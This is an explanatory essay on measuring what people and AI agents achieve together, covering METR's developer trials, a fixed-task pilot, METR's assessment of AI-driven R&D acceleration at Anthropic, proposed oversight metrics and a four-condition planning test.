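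For example, suppose two tasks each have six decisions. In the first, the agent makes each decision correctly 99% of the time. In the second, the right action is always the agent's top proposal, but the agent chooses it only half the time. Both tasks require six bits of help. Without help, the agent completes the first 94% of the time and the second 1.6% of the time, so no formula can correctly estimate both success rates from the number of bits alone. In the test, the folder and doubling tasks both had an estimated success rate of 0.4%, but the agent completed one 46% of the time and the other 96%.

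#### A different question from what the pair can do

All three methods use expert help, or finished work, to estimate what the agent would achieve *without* help. The same expert sessions could also provide some evidence about the composite system, but only with a different calculation.

By the Expert Completion Ratio, the agent alone succeeds on the training script about 13% of the time. If an expert chooses from ten proposals at every decision, the pair fails only if all ten are wrong at any decision. That happens about 11% of the time at the first decision (0.8^10) and almost never at the others, so the pair would succeed about 89% of the time. An evaluator who watched the expert help the agent finish the task but reported only the 13% would leave the expert's contribution out of the result.

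The 89% figure depends on the proposals being independent and the expert always recognising a good one. It also leaves out the expert's own ideas. If the agent never proposes checking the data loading, an expert who can only choose from its list cannot suggest it, while someone writing a plan could. The expert also has to read up to 30 proposals, which for a task this small might take as long as writing the plan.

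### Trials with and without AI

A trial with real users avoids much of this modelling. Researchers usually allow AI for some people or tasks and not for others. METR ran such a trial from February to June 2025 and found that AI tools made experienced open-source developers about 20% slower.

METR began a new trial in August 2025 with more developers and newer tools, but could not trust the results. Becker, Rush and colleagues explain in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (2026) that many developers refused to take part because they did not want to work without AI. METR had also cut pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably discouraged some of them.

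Suppose half of all developers work three times as fast with AI and refuse to join a trial that requires some work without it, while the other half work 1.2 times as fast and are happy to join. The trial would report a speed-up of 1.2. It would miss the developers who are best at directing agents, and they matter most for judging what a composite system can do.

Becker and colleagues also found time hard to measure when developers ran several agents at once. If someone spends an hour switching between four agents and all four finish their tasks, an evaluator could count either an hour or 15 minutes for each task. METR (2026) noticed another problem in the same trial. When they had agents, some developers had started to choose different tasks that suited the AI.

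### METR's pilot with one fixed task

Comparing two models avoids the refusals, because nobody has to work without AI. Giving everyone the same task stops people from choosing work that suits the agent. METR tried both ideas in a pilot that it published in November 2026.

METR randomly assigned participants to one of two Anthropic models, Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. Everyone had eight hours of active work to make the same fine-tuning script run faster. (Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model.) Participants with Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to match what those with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, so they reached the same result about 1.8 times as fast.

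This measures a composite system directly. It also counts the right kind of time for questions about human planning, because the limit applied to active human work, not to how long the agents ran. An agent that needs less human attention should therefore do better even if it runs no faster.

The 1.8-times speed-up compares Fable 5 with Opus 4.6, so it doesn't show how much either model helps compared with no AI. Fable 5 would make people 1.8 times as fast as they are without AI if Opus 4.6 made no difference on this task, but about 2.7 times as fast if Opus 4.6 already made them 1.5 times as fast.

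Measuring a speed-up in hours can also exaggerate small differences in quality, because optimizing a script usually brings large gains early and small ones later. Suppose people with the older model cut the script's running time to 41 minutes after four hours of work and to 40 minutes after eight. If people with a slightly better model reached 40 minutes after four hours, the speed-up would be 2, even though the two groups' scripts differed by only a minute at the four-hour mark. An evaluator should look at the whole curve of results against human time before putting much weight on one ratio.

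A speed-up on one task also does not establish how much a model helps with research in general. A script's running time is easy to check, and an agent can try many changes in eight hours. METR was mainly testing the method, and the pilot appeared as an unpolished note, which goes through less review than METR's main research and does not necessarily reflect the organisation's views.

The 1.8 does not show whether participants found the bottleneck themselves and told Fable 5 what to fix, or accepted whatever the model proposed. Comparing their results with those of each model working alone on the same script would show what the person added, and a record of who suggested each change would show whether that contribution was a plan.

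#### What such a trial might cost

Testing with people costs more than automated testing, though perhaps less than evaluators fear. The LessWrong post *we need to get serious about uplift studies* proposes a fixed set of tasks, each with an estimate of how long a person would need without AI. For example, a basic JavaScript interpreter might take an engineer from 2022 about 80 hours. For each new model, the evaluator would pay engineers to do the tasks with it and compare the times.

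The post estimates that testing with 50 one-hour tasks would cost around $10,000 per model, and perhaps ten times that with experts in cybersecurity or AI research. Using two or three engineers per task would make the result more reliable but increase the cost. By comparison, METR expected its 2024 protocol for testing agents that work alone to cost a few million dollars.

This design doesn't require anyone to work without AI either, but the measured speed-up is only as accurate as the estimates of how long the work would take without it. If the estimate is 80 hours and the true figure is 40, the apparent speed-up is twice the real one. As with time horizons, such errors matter less when evaluators compare two models on the same tasks.

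### When people change what they do

Speed is harder to define when having an agent changes which work people choose. METR distinguishes uplift on old tasks, uplift on new tasks and uplift in value, and shows that the three can differ substantially.

Suppose a researcher used to spend eight hours on analysis and two on coding. An agent makes the coding ten times as fast and doesn't help with the analysis. The old work now takes 8.2 hours instead of 10, so the uplift on old tasks is 1.2. Because coding is now faster, the researcher does more of it and starts spending five hours on each activity. Without the agent, that much coding would have taken 50 hours, and the whole day's work would have taken 55. The uplift on new tasks is 5.5. The value of the work probably rose by a factor between 1.2 and 5.5, since most of the extra code was not worth writing before.

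The same problem arises in staff surveys. METR (2026) asked technical workers separately about speed (the difference in how long tasks take) and value (what they, their team or their leadership would find valuable). The 349 respondents reported a median change in value of 1.4 to 2 times, though METR sees reasons to doubt that the true change is that large.

People who direct agents are especially likely to change what they do. An engineer with 25 agents will try ideas that nobody would have spent a day on. Value is the hardest of the three to measure, but it is the one that matters for judging risk, because a criminal's extra attacks or a company's extra experiments add danger only if some of them succeed.

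### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR's assessment of AI R&D acceleration at Anthropic measured the whole company, including its people and agents, as one system. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR assigned the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff to the assessment for eleven weeks. METR interviewed about 15 employees and reviewed figures on headcount and AI use.

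The main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, a benchmark index. METR estimated that scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

That interval is narrower than the real uncertainty. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* points out that it covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, not the choice of which models to include. When METR changed its assumptions about how difficult the benchmark tasks were, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of the alternatives fitted the data about equally well. The estimate fell to 1.4 when METR included other developers' models. METR said this may be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' are.

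So the benchmarks alone would not justify much confidence in a doubling. METR also relied on interviews and internal evidence, and most of the team settled on a factor of roughly two.

#### How much of the acceleration came from AI

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the increase by October 2026, an estimate that Lorica (2026) also reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*. Other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. One employee thought hiring was the biggest cause.

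The 80% applies to the increase in the rate of progress, not to the whole rate. If the rate doubled and AI supplied 80% of the increase, the company would have reached 1.2 times its old rate without AI, so AI made progress about 1.7 times as fast. At the ends of METR's overall range, 1.3 and 3 times the old rate, the speedup from AI would be about 1.2 and 2.1 times.

Employees gave far higher estimates in informal Slack polls, reporting on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times as fast at their work. METR treated this as very loose evidence.

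The two figures can both be true. If algorithms and computing power contribute equally to progress, as assumed earlier, doubling the pace of progress requires algorithms to improve three times as fast. If AI made 73% of the research work 12 times as fast and left the other 27% unchanged, the research as a whole would go three times as fast. People may also have been thinking of work they would once have skipped. A researcher told METR that some experiments hadn't seemed worth the day or two of setup, and that staff now tried many more ideas.

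Bot Mutiny reports that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training without human help, although researchers saw early signs that this might change soon. If that is right, most of the acceleration came from people and AI working together. An agent would have failed a test of whether it could do the most important research alone, even though progress was already about twice as fast as before.

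This is probably the best evidence so far that a composite system can matter before its agent is autonomous. But it doesn't show who did the planning, because staff who try many more ideas might be choosing them all themselves or taking most of them from the model.

#### What Anthropic redacted

METR may have seen evidence that could settle this. It published a table of what it had seen but could not describe, which lists estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks. Better planning by AI would remove the bottleneck if it is people choosing experiments, but if it is computing power, better planning would help only by wasting less of it. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check.

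METR disclosed two other facts that affect how far readers can rely on its judgement. Partway through, Anthropic cancelled a planned check of how it divided computing power between capabilities and safety, before METR had reached any conclusion. One member of METR's team had also discussed a job at Anthropic and turned down an offer, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work. METR also warned that its willingness to criticise redactions could affect its future access to companies.

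### Other measures of who does the work

An eleven-week assessment is too slow and expensive to repeat every month. METR's *Notes* describe several cheaper sources of evidence. Amy Deng analysed 5,305 transcripts of METR staff working with a coding agent to set an upper bound on how much time the agent could have saved. Other METR researchers sorted contributions to the NanoGPT Speedrun by whether people or agents made them. They also simulated having AI with a time horizon of about 200 hours. This required guessing about a model that did not exist, but it is one of the few ways to study a composite system before the AI in it is available.

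Transcripts are the most promising of these for separating planning from execution, because they record who suggested what. An evaluator could compare how often the person and the agent each named the next step. However, transcripts leave out whatever people thought through before typing.

*Measuring AI R&D Automation*, published in March 2026, proposes 14 measures for companies, governments and outside researchers. Lead author Alan Chan, of the research organisation GovAI, and his colleagues point out that current benchmarks mostly cover software engineering and largely neglect how researchers come up with ideas and decide which to pursue. Those two tasks make up much of a planner's work.

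Some of the measures could show whether people still do it:

| Measure | What it could show about planning |
|---|---|
| How researchers spend their time | Whether people mostly choose experiments, run them or check results |
| Use of AI in high-stakes decisions | Whether AI now makes important choices as well as carrying them out |
| Lists of what AI systems have permission to do | Which steps an agent can take without asking |
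| Reviews of how well oversight worked | Whether people who approved AI work caught its mistakes |
| Trials comparing people and AI | What each contributes to a task |

The paper rates the first three as the easiest starting points for a company that wants to know how automation affects oversight. Reviews of past oversight take the most work, and trials take much more effort than testing agents or surveying staff.

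No single measure would be enough. Suppose researchers spend half as much time choosing experiments as they did a year ago. AI may now choose most of them, or people may have become quicker at it. The first explanation is more likely if AI also takes part in more high-stakes decisions and has permission to start large experiments by itself.

Companies may not want to publish such data. The paper suggests that governments could collect some of it confidentially, for example as industry-wide totals, and that outsiders could estimate staff numbers and computing power use from public sources. But those outside estimates would provide very little information about planning, which has to be measured using records from inside the company.

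The paper also defines an "oversight gap", the difference between how much oversight a company's research needs and how much it gets. Automation could narrow this gap by freeing researchers from routine work. It could also widen the gap, because agents produce more work to review and researchers who stop writing code may lose the detailed knowledge they need to spot errors. Losing that knowledge could also make people worse planners. A trial with today's engineers, who learned by doing the work themselves, might therefore overestimate what a human planner will contribute in a few years.

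### A proposed test with four kinds of plan

None of the methods above isolates planning. Expert best-of-N limits the expert to the agent's own ideas, METR's pilot lets participants decide how to divide the work, and company-wide measures don't separate planning from other factors. The test proposed here is designed to change only the plan.

The evaluator would run one agent on the same tasks under four conditions:

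- **No plan.** The agent gets only the task, as in an ordinary autonomy evaluation.
- **A model's plan.** Another model writes the plan.
- **A novice's plan.** A person with general technical skills but no experience in the field writes it.
- **An expert's plan.** A specialist writes it.

Planners could inspect the task for up to 30 minutes, but could not see a solution. They would write at most 150 words and then leave. Software would time their investigation and their writing separately. The agent, its scaffold and its token budget would stay the same throughout. The evaluator would report the planning model's tokens separately. Scorers would not know which condition the work came from.

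The table shows what the results might look like for two invented agents.

| Condition | Agent A succeeds | Agent B succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| No plan | 10% | 10% |
| A model's plan | 25% | 11% |
| A novice's plan | 15% | 10% |
| An expert's plan | 60% | 14% |

Agent B gains almost nothing from any plan, so its main weakness is probably execution. Agent A executes well and plans badly.

For agent A, the source of the plan also matters. A model's plan raises the agent's success rate to 25% with no human work, so anyone with access to that model could get the same result. An evaluator should therefore count 25% as what the system can do without human help. The rise from 25% to 60% requires an expert. A criminal group without one would gain little by writing its own plans, but an AI company with many experts could get the full benefit immediately.

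#### How many runs and how much human time

The evaluator would need about 100 runs in each condition to have an 80% chance, the common standard, of detecting a difference between 10% and 25%. About 13 runs per condition would be enough to tell 10% from 60%. Running each of 25 tasks four times would give 100 runs per condition. That is a minimum, because four runs of one task provide less information than single runs of four different tasks.

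If an expert takes 15 minutes to write a plan, 25 plans take a little over six hours. Having a second expert plan each task independently would double that, but it would show how much the results depend on one person's skill. If each plan took the full 30 minutes, the two sets would take 25 hours of expert time, half of what the LessWrong proposal needs for a single round of its tasks.

Evaluators could also give the same plans to every later model. Because the plans stay fixed, this would largely address the worry that a human helper adapts to one model's weaknesses. Evaluators would have to keep the plans secret, or a later model might learn them in training. Old plans might also hold back a better agent, but evaluators could detect this because the agent would do better in the no-plan condition.

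#### Where the test could go wrong

Agents may ignore a written plan, as the smaller models in an earlier experiment often did. The evaluator should check the transcripts to see whether the agent followed the plan, and repeat some runs with the scaffold releasing one step at a time. If agent B improved a lot when it could not skip ahead, its weakness would be in sticking to a plan rather than in carrying out each step.

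The choice of tasks could also determine the result, since a plan may add little when the agent can easily retry. Some tasks should therefore allow only one attempt, or have simulated defenders who respond to mistakes. Others should take long enough that the agent can't try many approaches.

Some tasks can't be planned in advance. The evaluator could rerun those tasks and let the expert return after each stage, recording every minute of help. If success rose from 10% to 50% with the first ten minutes of help and to 60% with the next hour, someone directing many agents at once could get most of the benefit. If success rose only a little with each visit, the expert would have to stay with one agent for most of the job.
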